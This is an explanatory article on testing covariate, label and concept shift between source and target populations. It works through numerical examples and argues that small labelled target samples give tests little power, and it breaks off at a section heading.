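# Testing covariate, label and concept shift from data, and why small target samples leave the tests with little power

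## Source and target populations, and what a statistical test reports

Dataset shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the population that supplied the data for a prediction model and the population in which the model is used. For example, a hospital may adopt a diagnostic model built from another hospital's patients, or a lender may score this year's applicants with a model fitted to earlier years' records. Statisticians call the population with plentiful data the source population, and they call the population they want to learn about the target population. They usually want to know how often the model will be wrong in the target population.

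A model's error rate in the source population can be a poor guide to its error rate in the target population. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives the example of clinical models that help with diagnosis, triage and treatment. Developers have built many of these models from predominantly white patient populations, and hospitals with more diverse patients then use them. If such a model makes more mistakes on the kinds of patient who are more common in the new hospital, its error rate there will be higher than the published one, even if the disease behaves the same way in both places.

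The direct remedy is to find out the true outcomes for a sample of the target population and count the model's mistakes. Outcomes are often slow or expensive to obtain, so the sample may be very small. Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, give an example from a South African study that followed 16,667 people without HIV from 2004 to 2011. Their model predicted who would acquire HIV from age, sex, marital status, wealth, number of recent partners and two facts about the person's community. The source population was 12,385 people in urban and rural communities, and the target population was 1,418 people in peri-urban communities where few people received antiretroviral treatment. The researchers trained the model on half of the source data and then acted as if they had outcomes for only 50 people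 from the target. Those 50 gave an error rate of 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 36%. The remaining target data, held back as a check, also gave 24%, with an interval from 22% to 26%. The small sample's estimate was accurate, but a researcher with only those 50 outcomes could not have told whether the model was wrong for one person in eight or for more than one in three.

That calculation did not use the thousands of source cases. Using them requires assuming that some part of the distribution is the same in both populations, since otherwise the two could differ arbitrarily and the source data would provide no information about the target. When Qiu and colleagues assumed that people with the same features had the same chance of infection in both populations, the confidence interval shrank by more than half. The part of the distribution assumed to be the same determines whether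 data can be used to check the assumption.

### Two ways to split a joint distribution

X denotes the features, the inputs that the model sees, and Y denotes the label, the outcome that it predicts. A third variable, A, is 1 for cases from the source population and 0 for cases from the target population. The number of labelled target cases is m. The risk is the average loss of a fixed model in the target population, E[loss(X, Y) | A = 0]. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

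The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of features and label. As Kouw and Loog's *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) sets out, it splits into two factors in two different ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) describes how common each kind of case is, regardless of outcome. P(Y | X) is the chance of each outcome for a case with given features, which a prediction model is trained to estimate. In the other split, P(Y) is how common each outcome is, such as the prevalence of a disease, and P(X | Y) describes what cases with a given outcome look like. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) gives a medical example in which prevalence differs between two populations, but sick people's body temperature and heart rate follow the same pattern in both.

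A made-up clinic records one feature, fever, for 1,000 patients. Of the 200 who are ill, 160 have a fever, as do 80 of the 800 who are healthy. Starting from the label, the share of patients who are both ill and feverish is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Starting from the feature, 240 patients have a fever and two thirds of them are ill, which gives the same share, 0.24 × 0.667 = 0.16. Both calculations describe the same clinic, but they use different quantities that might stay the same when the model is used elsewhere.

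Statisticians express "staying the same" as independence from A. X is independent of A (X ⊥ A) if knowing which population a patient comes from gives no information about their features. Y is conditionally independent of A given X (Y ⊥ A | X) if, once you know a patient's features, knowing the population gives no further information about the outcome. The populations may still differ in how many people are ill, provided the features account for the whole difference. The usual shift conditions are four independence statements of this kind, one for each factor above.

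### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the data might contradict. Suppose that 20% of the source population has a disease, and investigators label m = 50 people from the target population to see whether the prevalence there is also 20%. The null hypothesis is that the two prevalences are equal. The source prevalence is treated as known because it is estimated from a large sample. With 12,385 people, as in the HIV example, its margin of uncertainty would be under one percentage point.

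Fifty people drawn from a population with a prevalence of 20% will seldom include exactly ten patients. The standard error measures how much the sample proportion typically varies from one sample to the next. For a true proportion p and sample size m, it is √(p(1 − p)/m), which here is √(0.20 × 0.80/50) = 0.057, or nearly six percentage points. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of an estimate. The HIV model's error rate had a standard error of 0.060, so its interval extended about twelve percentage points each way.

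Say that 14 of the 50 turn out to be ill, which is 28%. The test statistic is the distance from the null value in standard errors:

z = (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.057 = 1.41

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions of the calculation are true. Treating the sample proportion as normally distributed gives a p-value of about 0.16. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 0.21, and the two differ because a sample of fifty is fairly small. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, from the US standards institute's handbook for engineers, accepts the normal approximation when the expected numbers of positive and negative cases are both at least five. Here they are 10 and 40.

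In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) explain that a p-value describes the data in relation to a hypothesis, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. The value 0.16 is therefore not the probability that the prevalence is unchanged. This misreading is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found it and related errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

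Many users of tests reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05. The size of a test is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis, so this rule aims for a size of 5%. In the example, the rule rejects when z is below -1.96 or above 1.96, which corresponds to a sample prevalence below 8.9% or above 31.1%. The investigators therefore reject if they find four or fewer patients, or sixteen or more.

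Power is the probability of rejecting when the null hypothesis is false in some stated way. It has no single value for a given test, because a big departure is easier to detect than a small one. Researchers often plan for 80% power. To find the target prevalence p₁ at which 50 cases provide it, take the formula from NIST's *Sample sizes required*, which links the size, the power, the sample and the difference to be found:

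p₁ − 0.20 = 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/50) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/50)

The first term on the right is 0.111, the distance from 20% up to the rejection threshold of 31.1%. The second term is needed because a true prevalence of exactly 31.1% would put only about half of all samples above the threshold. For 80% of samples to fall above it, the true prevalence must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, and this standard error depends on p₁. Since p₁ appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trying values. At p₁ = 0.36, the left side is 0.160 and the right side is 0.168, so the prevalence is too low. At p₁ = 0.37, the left side is 0.170 and the right side is still 0.168, so a prevalence of 37% is enough.

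To detect an increase with 80% power, the test therefore needs a target prevalence of at least about 37%, nearly twice that of the source. To detect a decrease with the same power, it needs a prevalence of about 6% or less, where the normal approximation is no longer trustworthy. If the true target prevalence is 30%, 1.5 times the source prevalence, the test detects the difference about 43% of the time. At 25%, it detects the difference about 16% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 140 labelled cases for a prevalence of 30% and about 530 for 25%, so a non-rejection with 50 cases does not rule out differences that would matter to a clinic.

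### Detecting a change and testing a shift condition

Testing whether the data has changed is different from testing whether the shift condition holds, though the terminology makes the two easy to confuse. Covariate shift is named for a change in the covariates, or features, but the assumption that justifies using source data is that P(Y | X) stays the same. A test that finds a difference in P(X) does not check this assumption.

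Suppose two other clinics adopt the rule of thumb used by the clinic in the earlier example, that a patient with a fever is ill.

| | Source clinic | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 24% | 36% | 36% |
| Patients who are ill | 20% | 37% | 27% |
| Ill, among those with a fever | 67% | 82% | 67% |
| Ill, among those without | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| Fever, among the ill | 80% | 80% | 88% |
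| Fever, among the healthy | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Error rate of the rule | 12% | 14% | 15% |

Fever is equally common in clinics B and C, and more common in both than at the source. With enough patients, a test on temperatures alone would detect a change in both clinics, but it could not tell the two apart. Covariate shift holds only in clinic C, because a fever in clinic B is a stronger sign of illness than it was at the source. In clinic B, P(X | Y) is the same as at the source, so fever is as common as before among the ill and among the healthy, but more patients are ill. An analyst in clinic B who saw the rise in fevers, concluded that it was covariate shift and reweighted the source data accordingly would be only slightly wrong about the error rate, expecting 15% instead of the true 14%, but would tell patients with a fever that their chance of being ill was 67% when it was 82%.

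In *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) separate these matters by testing one null hypothesis for the joint distribution and one for each of the four factors. In their experiments on real data, the tests detected a change in the features both where covariate shift looked plausible and where it was false. In one experiment, the source was MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and the targets included a growing share of images from a similar collection, USPS. The tests promptly detected a change in the features but found no evident change in P(Y | X). A model reweighted for the change in features predicted better than an unweighted one, which fits with covariate shift being at least roughly true there. In another experiment, the researchers divided each class of photographs or product reviews unevenly between source and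 target, so that only the class proportions differed and covariate shift was false by construction. Except where the imbalance was slight, the tests detected changes in both the features and P(Y | X).

A change in the features contradicts the shift condition that requires P(X) to be the same in both populations. The null hypothesis for covariate shift is Y ⊥ A | X, so rejecting it is evidence against covariate shift. Someone monitoring a model for change learns something definite from a rejection, but an analyst who wants to borrow source data hopes the test will not reject, and Wasserstein and Lazar caution that a large p-value is not in itself evidence for the null hypothesis.

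## The four shift conditions and how they differ

Each of the four shift conditions keeps one factor of the joint distribution the same in both populations and leaves the rest free to change. Qiu and colleagues state them as independence from A:

- Covariate shift: cases with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both populations. P(Y | X, A = 1) = P(Y | X, A = 0), or Y ⊥ A | X.
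- Label shift: cases with the same outcome have the same mix of features in both populations. P(X | Y, A = 1) = P(X | Y, A = 0), or X ⊥ A | Y.
- Concept shift in the features: every kind of case is equally common in both populations. P(X | A = 1) = P(X | A = 0), or X ⊥ A.
- Concept shift in the labels: every outcome is equally common in both populations. P(Y | A = 1) = P(Y | A = 0), or Y ⊥ A.

Covariate shift and label shift are named after the part that may change, whereas the concept shift conditions are named after the part whose distribution stays the same. Concept shift "in the features", for example, means that the features keep their distribution while their relation to the label may change.

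All four statements are also true if the populations do not differ at all. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines the conditions more narrowly. Its definition of covariate shift, for example, requires that P(X) differ and P(Y | X) stay the same. The broader version suits an analyst who wants to borrow source data, since borrowing is just as legitimate if P(X) is the same.

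The condition determines how the source data can be used. Under covariate shift, source outcomes can be used to estimate how often people with given features fall ill, and only the mix of features has to come from the target. Under concept shift in the features, the source data can be used to estimate the mix of features, but the source outcomes do not help. This can happen when a hospital changes its criteria for a diagnosis. It still sees the same kinds of patient, but its old records follow the old criteria. Qiu and colleagues note that this condition also covers semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones.

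### One source population and four targets

The table compares a made-up source population of 1,000 people with four possible targets of the same size, one for each condition. Half of the source population is sick. The only feature is a symptom, which 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have.

| | Source | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift in the features | Concept shift in the labels |
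|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part that must stay the same | | Y given X | X given Y | X | Y |
| Sick, with the symptom | 400 | 640 | 640 | 300 | 300 |
| Sick, without it | 100 | 40 | 160 | 100 | 200 |
| Healthy, with the symptom | 100 | 160 | 40 | 200 | 100 |
| Healthy, without it | 400 | 160 | 160 | 400 | 400 |
| People with the symptom | 50% | 80% | 68% | 50% | 40% |
| People who are sick | 50% | 68% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
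| Sick, among those with the symptom | 80% | 80% | 94% | 60% | 75% |
| Sick, among those without | 20% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| Symptom, among the sick | 80% | 94% | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Symptom, among the healthy | 20% | 50% | 20% | 33% | 20% |

In the covariate shift column, the share of people with the symptom rises from 50% to 80%, while the chance of illness stays at 80% with the symptom and 20% without, as in the source. This gives 640 sick people among the 800 with the symptom and 40 among the 200 without, so prevalence rises to 68%. In the label shift column, prevalence rises to 80% instead, and the symptom stays as common as in the source among the sick and among the healthy. A person with the symptom now has a 94% chance of being sick, and a person without it has a 50% chance.

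In the column for concept shift in the features, half the people have the symptom, as in the source, but only 60% of those with the symptom are sick. In the column for concept shift in the labels, half the people are sick, but only 60% of the sick people have the symptom, as might happen if many had already taken a drug that suppresses it.

A rule that classifies people with the symptom as sick and everyone else as healthy is wrong for 20% of the source population. Its error rate stays at 20% in the covariate shift and label shift columns but rises to 30% in both concept shift columns. The error rate is stable under covariate and label shift only because of the numbers in this example. At the source, the rule is wrong for exactly 20% of each group, whether people are grouped by symptom or by sickness, so changing the mix of these groups makes no difference. In the fever clinics described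 earlier, the rule was wrong more often for patients with a fever, so covariate shift raised its error rate.

### Where the names come from

Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The paper considers sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed covariates often have a different distribution from those in the whole population. Shimodaira proposed weighting each observation by the density ratio, which is the density of its covariates in the population divided by their density in the data. Weighting helps when the model is too simple to capture the true relation between X and Y, because the model then fits best where most of the population lies. Shimodaira also showed that when the model has the correct form, the ordinary unweighted fit is the best choice in large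 samples.

Shimodaira's definition of covariate shift, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote it, mentions only a difference in the distribution of the covariates. Later authors usually added that P(Y | X) stays the same. However, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that gave two non-equivalent definitions, and another that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y | X), which the usual definition rules out.

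Label shift has had more names. Economists studied it in the 1970s as choice-based sampling. Amos Storkey's chapter in Quiñonero-Candela's *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) called it prior probability shift, since P(Y) is the probability of a label before anyone looks at the features. Zhang and colleagues, in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), called it target shift, where "target" means the label, not the target population. Lipton, Wang and Smola used the name label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018).

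Concept shift is the name most likely to mislead, because authors use it differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues defined two versions, which correspond to the two conditions above. In the first, P(X) stays the same while P(Y | X) changes, and in the second, P(Y) stays the same while P(X | Y) changes. Zhang and colleagues called the second version conditional shift. Many other authors use concept shift, or concept drift, for any change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) changes. In their usage, the label shift column of the table is a case of concept shift, because the chance of illness given the symptom has risen from 80% to 94%. The difference matters for borrowing data, because source data are useful under the assumption X ⊥ A, whereas a change in P(Y | X) means only that covariate shift is false.

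### Which conditions can hold together

If covariate shift and concept shift in the features both hold, the two populations are identical, because they share P(X) and P(Y | X), whose product is the joint distribution. The same is true if label shift and concept shift in the labels both hold, because the populations then share P(Y) and P(X | Y), which also multiply to the joint distribution.

Maia Polo and colleagues use a version of this result that also measures the size of a change. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the target population's average of the logarithm of the density ratio. It is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The divergence between the joint distributions splits in two ways:

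KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y | X)

KL(X, Y) = KL(Y) + KL(X | Y)

In the covariate shift column of the table, all of the divergence in the upper equation comes from X, since P(Y | X) has not changed. In the lower equation, about a third comes from Y and two thirds from X given Y. No term can be negative, so if the populations differ at all, each right-hand side has at least one positive term. At least two of the four conditions are then false, and any two that are true must come from different equations.

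Both concept shift conditions hold if the joint distribution of X and Y changes while their separate distributions stay the same. Suppose that X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, that Y = X in the source, and that Y = 1 − X in the target. Both X and Y are uniform in both populations, yet a model that predicts Y perfectly in the source is wrong on every target example. An analyst who compared the features and labels separately would find no difference between the populations, however large the samples.

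Under covariate shift, P(Y) can stay the same if the features change in ways whose effects on P(Y) cancel out. Suppose the symptom has three grades, and 20% of people with no symptom, 50% with a mild one and 80% with a severe one are sick. Prevalence is 50% if a third of the population is in each grade, and also if half has no symptom and half has a severe one. Swapping the roles of X and Y gives an example of label shift with P(X) unchanged.

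Covariate shift and label shift are harder to combine. To see why, let w(x, y) be the probability of a combination of feature and label in the target, divided by its probability in the source, and assume that the target has no combinations that are absent from the source. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, sets out what each condition implies for this ratio. Under covariate shift, P(Y | X) cancels and leaves a function of x alone:

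w(x, y) = P(x | A = 0) / P(x | A = 1)

Under label shift, P(X | Y) cancels and leaves a function of y alone:

w(x, y) = P(y | A = 0) / P(y | A = 1)

Suppose both conditions hold and every combination of x and y can occur. The covariate shift formula for w does not contain y, and the label shift formula does not contain x, so changing either variable alone cannot change w. The ratio w is therefore the same number for every combination. Since probabilities add up to 1 in both populations, that number is 1, and the populations are identical. All four combinations occur in the source table, so no target that differs from it can satisfy both conditions.

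The proof fails when some combinations are impossible. Suppose instead that all 500 sick people in the source have the symptom and no healthy person does. In the target, 800 people are sick and 200 are healthy, and again all the sick and none of the healthy have the symptom. Covariate shift holds because, in both populations, everyone with the symptom is sick and nobody without it is. Label shift also holds because the symptom is equally common among the sick in both populations, and equally common among the healthy. Yet prevalence rises from 50% to 80%. The ratio w is 1.6 for the sick and 0.4 for the healthy, and proving the two equal would require a combination that never occurs, such as a healthy person with the symptom.

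Covariate shift and label shift can thus both hold despite a real change if the features determine the label, as a clear photograph determines whether an animal is a cat or a dog. He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, point out that the features leave little doubt about the label in most of the tasks researchers use to study adaptation, such as recognising digits or objects, unlike in tasks such as estimating a person's age from a photograph. Even when the features determine the label, label shift also requires the mix of images within each class to stay the same. If the target's cat pictures include more kittens, covariate shift may still hold but label shift does not. When the features leave some doubt about the label, covariate shift fails if only the class proportions change, as in the experiment by Maia Polo and colleagues with unevenly divided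 classes.

### What causal direction suggests

Without labels from the target, researchers often cannot tell from the data which condition holds, so they reason from cause and effect. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf and colleagues distinguished causal learning, which predicts an effect from its causes, from anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effects. They assumed the independence of cause and mechanism, meaning that how common a cause is gives no information about how it produces its effect.

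If the features cause the label (a causal problem), P(X) describes the cause and P(Y | X) describes the mechanism. A change in P(X) then gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y | X), so covariate shift is plausible. If the label causes the features (an anticausal problem), the mechanism is P(X | Y), and label shift is the plausible condition. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), classifiers more often seem to solve anticausal problems, although the intuition that a classifier should withstand covariate shift applies to causal ones.

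Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift as occurring only in causal problems, where the features cause the label, and prior probability shift as occurring only in anticausal problems, where the label causes the features. Their example of a causal problem is credit card fraud, because a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Medical diagnosis is their anticausal example, because diseases produce symptoms. The independence statements of Qiu and colleagues do not mention causes, so each can be true or false in either kind of problem, though causal direction is still a reason to believe one.

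Lipton and colleagues illustrate the anticausal case with a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still used in January, when the model finds it in 5%. Suppose the true prevalence in January is 5%, and 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of other patients have a cough. In August, a patient with a cough has a 1.8% chance of pneumonia. In January, if the disease still causes coughs as often as before, the chance is 49%. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would still use 1.8% in January.

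But the causal argument covers only a change in how often the cause occurs, and is not evidence that the mechanism has stayed the same. The pneumonia outbreak may coincide with a wave of colds that raises the share of patients without pneumonia who have a cough from 5% to 20%. P(X | Y) has then changed, even though pneumonia still causes coughs, and the chance of pneumonia given a cough is 19% instead of the 49% it would be without the colds.

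How cases enter a dataset can also matter more than the causal direction. Suppose researchers who want to predict lung cancer from smoking recruit 500 people with cancer and 500 without, to have enough cancer cases. If they recruit at random within each group, they change P(Y) but preserve the smoking habits within each group. Label shift then relates their data to the general population, even though smoking causes cancer, which would otherwise suggest covariate shift. Choice-based sampling in economics works the same way, as when surveyors interview travellers on buses and in car parks to study how income affects the choice of transport.

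Unmeasured causes weaken the argument further. Schölkopf and colleagues analysed the simplest setting, with one cause, one effect and no unobserved confounders (hidden variables that influence both). In real data, the features are seldom the only causes of the label. The number of sexual partners affects a person's risk of HIV, but so does the share of those partners with untreated HIV. If a model uses only the number of partners, P(Y | X) will differ between communities with different treatment coverage, even though that number affects risk.

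Many models also use both causes and effects of the outcome as features. A clinical model might predict a disease from smoking history, which is a cause, and a blood test, which responds to the disease. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) concludes that covariate shift holds in this case only if the change of population does not act directly on the effect features. If the target hospital's blood test gives more false positives than the source hospital's, a positive result there is weaker evidence of disease, so patients with identical records at the two hospitals can have different chances of being ill.

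Some evidence supports the independence principle itself. If P(X) carries no information about P(Y | X) in causal problems, extra unlabelled cases should not improve predictions there. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) explains that they may help in anticausal problems, because P(X) and P(Y | X) can then share information. Schölkopf and colleagues compared this prediction with results from three other studies and found support for it. This evidence bears on dataset shift only indirectly, because two factors can be uninformative about each other within one population and still both change in the next.

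Applying the argument also requires knowing the causal direction, which is hard to infer from data on X and Y alone. Researchers often infer causal structure by testing for conditional independence, but those tests need a third variable to condition on. The direction therefore normally comes from knowledge of the subject.

### Factorizable joint shift

Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered it impossible to solve problems in which both P(X) and P(Y | X) change. Later researchers have identified a class of such changes that is still manageable. He and colleagues introduce it with a hospital whose patients are less healthy than the general population and also richer. Anyone who uses the hospital's data to predict health from wealth has to deal with selection on the label and on the feature at once. He and colleagues therefore assume only that the density ratio is the product of a function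 of x and a function of y, a condition they call factorizable joint shift:

w(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

Covariate shift is the special case where v is 1 for every label, and label shift is the one where u is 1 for every feature value.

If a table has two feature values and two labels, and all four combinations are possible, factorizable joint shift means that the odds ratio is the same in the source and target populations. The source odds ratio is the number of sick people with the symptom times the number of healthy people without it, divided by the product of the other two counts, which gives (400 × 400)/(100 × 100) = 16. The odds ratio is also 16 in the covariate shift and label shift columns, but it is 6 in both concept shift columns, so neither of those two is a factorizable joint shift.

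Now suppose we double the weight of every sick person in the source, and then double the weight of everyone with the symptom. Scaled back to 1,000 people, the new population has 667 sick people with the symptom and 83 without it, and 83 healthy people with the symptom and 167 without it. The odds ratio is still 16. However, the chance of illness given the symptom has risen from 80% to 89%, which rules out covariate shift, and the chance of the symptom given illness has risen by the same amount, which rules out label shift. Tasche (2026) proves in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that every factorizable joint shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift, for numerical labels as well as for categories.

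The extra flexibility makes factorizable joint shift harder to use without target labels, because unlabelled target data show only how P(X) has changed, and different choices of u and v can produce the same change. For example, setting v to 1 always works, and it attributes the whole change to the features, as covariate shift does. Tasche's earlier paper, *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), concludes that factorizable joint shift is not much more general than its two special cases but, unlike them, cannot be fully identified from unlabelled target data without further assumptions.

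He and colleagues added the assumption that u takes only a few distinct values. They tested their method on synthetic data modelled on the hospital example, scoring predictions by negative log-likelihood (lower is better). A model trained only on source data scored 0.765, and one trained on target data scored 0.600. Correcting for covariate shift alone gave 0.771 and correcting for label shift alone gave 0.773, so neither correction helped. Their own method scored 0.626. The synthetic data were built to satisfy both of their assumptions, which an analyst with real hospital records would have to justify separately.

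## What can be tested with and without target labels

Data can contradict a shift condition only if the condition makes some observations impossible or very unlikely. Whether it does depends on what investigators can observe in the target population. They may have only features, as when a hospital has new patients' records but not yet their diagnoses. They may have only labels, as when a health authority publishes a district's disease rate without patient records. Labelled pairs, which give both the features and the label for each person, are the most informative and usually the most expensive.

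The table shows whether each kind of target data could ever contradict each condition. It assumes plentiful labelled source data, large target samples, and a source in which every combination of feature and label can occur.

| Shift condition | Target features only | Target labels only | Labelled target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | No | Yes, if prevalence is outside the range that the source allows | Yes |
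| Label shift | Yes, if the features are not a mixture of the source's classes | No | Yes |
| Concept shift in the features | Yes, if the features have changed | No | Yes, but the labels add nothing |
| Concept shift in the labels | No | Yes, if the labels have changed | Yes, but the features add nothing |

The two concept shift conditions are the simplest to test. Each requires one variable to have the same distribution in both populations, so investigators can check it by comparing that variable's distributions. Data on the other variable don't help, because the condition allows any change in the relation between the two variables.

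Covariate shift and label shift concern the relation between features and labels, so labelled pairs are the natural data for testing them. Maia Polo and colleagues designed their tests for such pairs, although tests of a conditional distribution have limits. Without pairs, investigators can still sometimes find evidence against label shift from the features alone, or against covariate shift from the labels alone.

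### Why features alone cannot contradict covariate shift

Covariate shift allows the target to have any mix of features. Whatever mix investigators observe, they can assign each person the chance of illness found in the source data among people with the same features. This gives a joint distribution of features and illness that matches the observed features exactly and satisfies covariate shift. Unlabelled target records therefore cannot rule out covariate shift, however many there are and however much they differ from the source.

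In the source table used earlier, 80% of people with the symptom are sick, as are 20% of people without it. If 90% of the target population has the symptom, covariate shift implies a prevalence of 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74%. If nobody has it, covariate shift implies 20%. Both symptom rates are consistent with covariate shift.

The construction requires common support: every feature value in the target must also occur in the source. If the target includes children and the source does not, the source data cannot be used to estimate a child's chance of illness. Unlabelled records can reveal this problem, which is a good reason not to use source data for children, but they do not show that P(Y | X) has changed. Tasche (2026) assumes common support for features and labels together and calls this a rather strong assumption.

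*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* states that source pairs and unlabelled target features contain no information about P(Y | X) in the target. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) compares this problem to a familiar one in causal research. When researchers compare patients treated with a drug to untreated patients, they usually assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and recovery. The data cannot confirm this, because nobody observes how the treated patients would have fared without the drug.

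Target labels alone can sometimes rule out covariate shift. In the example, a person's chance of illness is either 20% or 80%, depending on the symptom, so under covariate shift the overall prevalence in the target population must lie between those figures. A published disease rate of 90% would contradict covariate shift, even if no individual patient records were available.

### Why features alone can contradict label shift

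Under label shift, only the proportions of sick and healthy people can change, not the mix of features within each group. As Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, sets out, the target features must therefore be a mixture of the source's class distributions. With two classes, this means that

P(X | A = 0) = π · P(X | Y = 1, A = 1) + (1 − π) · P(X | Y = 0, A = 1)

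where π is the target prevalence. In the source table, 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have the symptom, so its share in the target must be

0.80π + 0.20(1 − π) = 0.20 + 0.60π

Under label shift, the share of the target population with the symptom rises from 20% to 80% as the prevalence of the disease, π, rises from 0 to 1. A share of 90% would require π = 0.70/0.60, or a prevalence of 117%. Investigators who found the symptom in 90% of a large target sample could therefore reject label shift without diagnosing anyone.

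Any share between 20% and 80% fits some prevalence, so a single yes-or-no feature gives a weak check. More detailed features restrict the target more. Take the earlier symptom with three grades, for which the chance of illness is 20% with no symptom, 50% with a mild one and 80% with a severe one, and let a third of the source population be in each grade. The grades are then distributed as follows:

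| | No symptom | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people in the source | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| Healthy people in the source | 53% | 33% | 13% |
| Everyone in the target | 33% | 17% | 50% |

A third of the sick and a third of the healthy have mild symptoms, so a third of any mixture of the two groups does too. In the target, the share is only half that, which contradicts label shift. An analyst who recorded only whether people had any symptom would miss this, because the target's share of 67% fits a prevalence of exactly 50%, given that 87% of the sick and 47% of the healthy in the source have a symptom.

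Simplifying the features can thus hide a violation of label shift, but it cannot create one. If sick people have the same distribution of grades in both populations, they also have the same chance of any symptom. A researcher can therefore test label shift on a summary of the features, such as a classifier's score, and treat a rejection as evidence against label shift for the full features. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that covariate shift, in contrast, can hold for the full features and fail for simplified ones. Suppose that the chance of illness at each grade is the same in the target above as in the source, so that covariate shift holds for the three grades. It still fails if the data record only whether a person has any symptom. Among people with a symptom, 65% are sick in the source but 72.5% in the target, because more of the target's symptoms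 are severe.

More classes make the check weaker, because a mixture of many distributions can match more targets. They can also make the prevalences impossible to work out. If one disease produces the same distribution of symptoms as a mixture of two others, different prevalences of the three diseases can produce the same overall distribution. Lecestre rules this out by assuming that the class distributions are linearly independent.

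### One symptom share and three prevalences

Suppose now that 32% of the target population has the symptom, in its original yes-or-no form. The source share was 50%, so concept shift in the features is false. The other three conditions all remain possible, but they imply different things about the target:

| Condition assumed | Prevalence | Sick, among those with the symptom | Sick, among those without |
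|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Covariate shift | 39% | 80% | 20% |
| Concept shift in the labels | 50% | Unknown | Unknown |

Under label shift, 0.20 + 0.60π = 0.32, so the prevalence π is 20%. Under covariate shift, prevalence is 0.32 × 0.80 + 0.68 × 0.20 = 39%. Concept shift in the labels keeps the source prevalence of 50% but does not determine how many of the sick have the symptom. Data from more unlabelled patients would make the estimate of 32% more precise but would not help to choose among the three rows.

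The assumed type of shift also affects the estimated risk. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that source data and target features determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift fix P(Y | X) in the target. They illustrate this with two normal distributions, one for each class, mixed in different proportions in the source and the target. Covariate shift and label shift both fit the resulting features but lead to different error rates.

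Here, a rule that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of 39% under covariate shift and 20% under label shift. A rule that calls people sick if they have the symptom has an error rate of 20% under both, so Garg and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they say that the two error rates differ for every classifier. Under concept shift in the labels, this symptom rule's error rate could be anything from 18%, if everyone with the symptom is sick, to 82%, if nobody with it is.

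Garg and colleagues also propose a way to predict accuracy without target labels. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's source accuracy, then use the share of target cases above the same threshold as the predicted target accuracy. In their experiments on images and text, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. By their theorem, the method must still fail under some shifts, and users cannot tell when from the unlabelled data.

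Knowing the prevalence in the target can rule out more conditions than additional unlabelled records can. Suppose a registry reports how many people in the target are sick but not which ones. A figure of 20% would rule out covariate shift and concept shift in the labels, 39% would rule out label shift and concept shift in the labels, and 30% would rule out all four conditions. Tasche's 2026 paper notes that researchers have seldom studied this situation, in which the target's feature and label distributions are both known but its feature-label pairs are not.

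Even then, a match does not prove the condition that the data did not rule out. Covariate shift predicts a target with a 32% symptom share and a 39% prevalence, but the same totals are possible if only 60% of people with the symptom are sick, instead of 80%. Factorizable joint shift is even harder to rule out. Tasche's 2023 paper explains that, with two classes, it can fit any target feature distribution together with any prevalence strictly between 0 and 100%. For the 30% prevalence, it gives 219 sick people with the symptom and 81 without it out of 1,000 people, which keeps the odds ratio at 16.

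### A test of the mixture restriction

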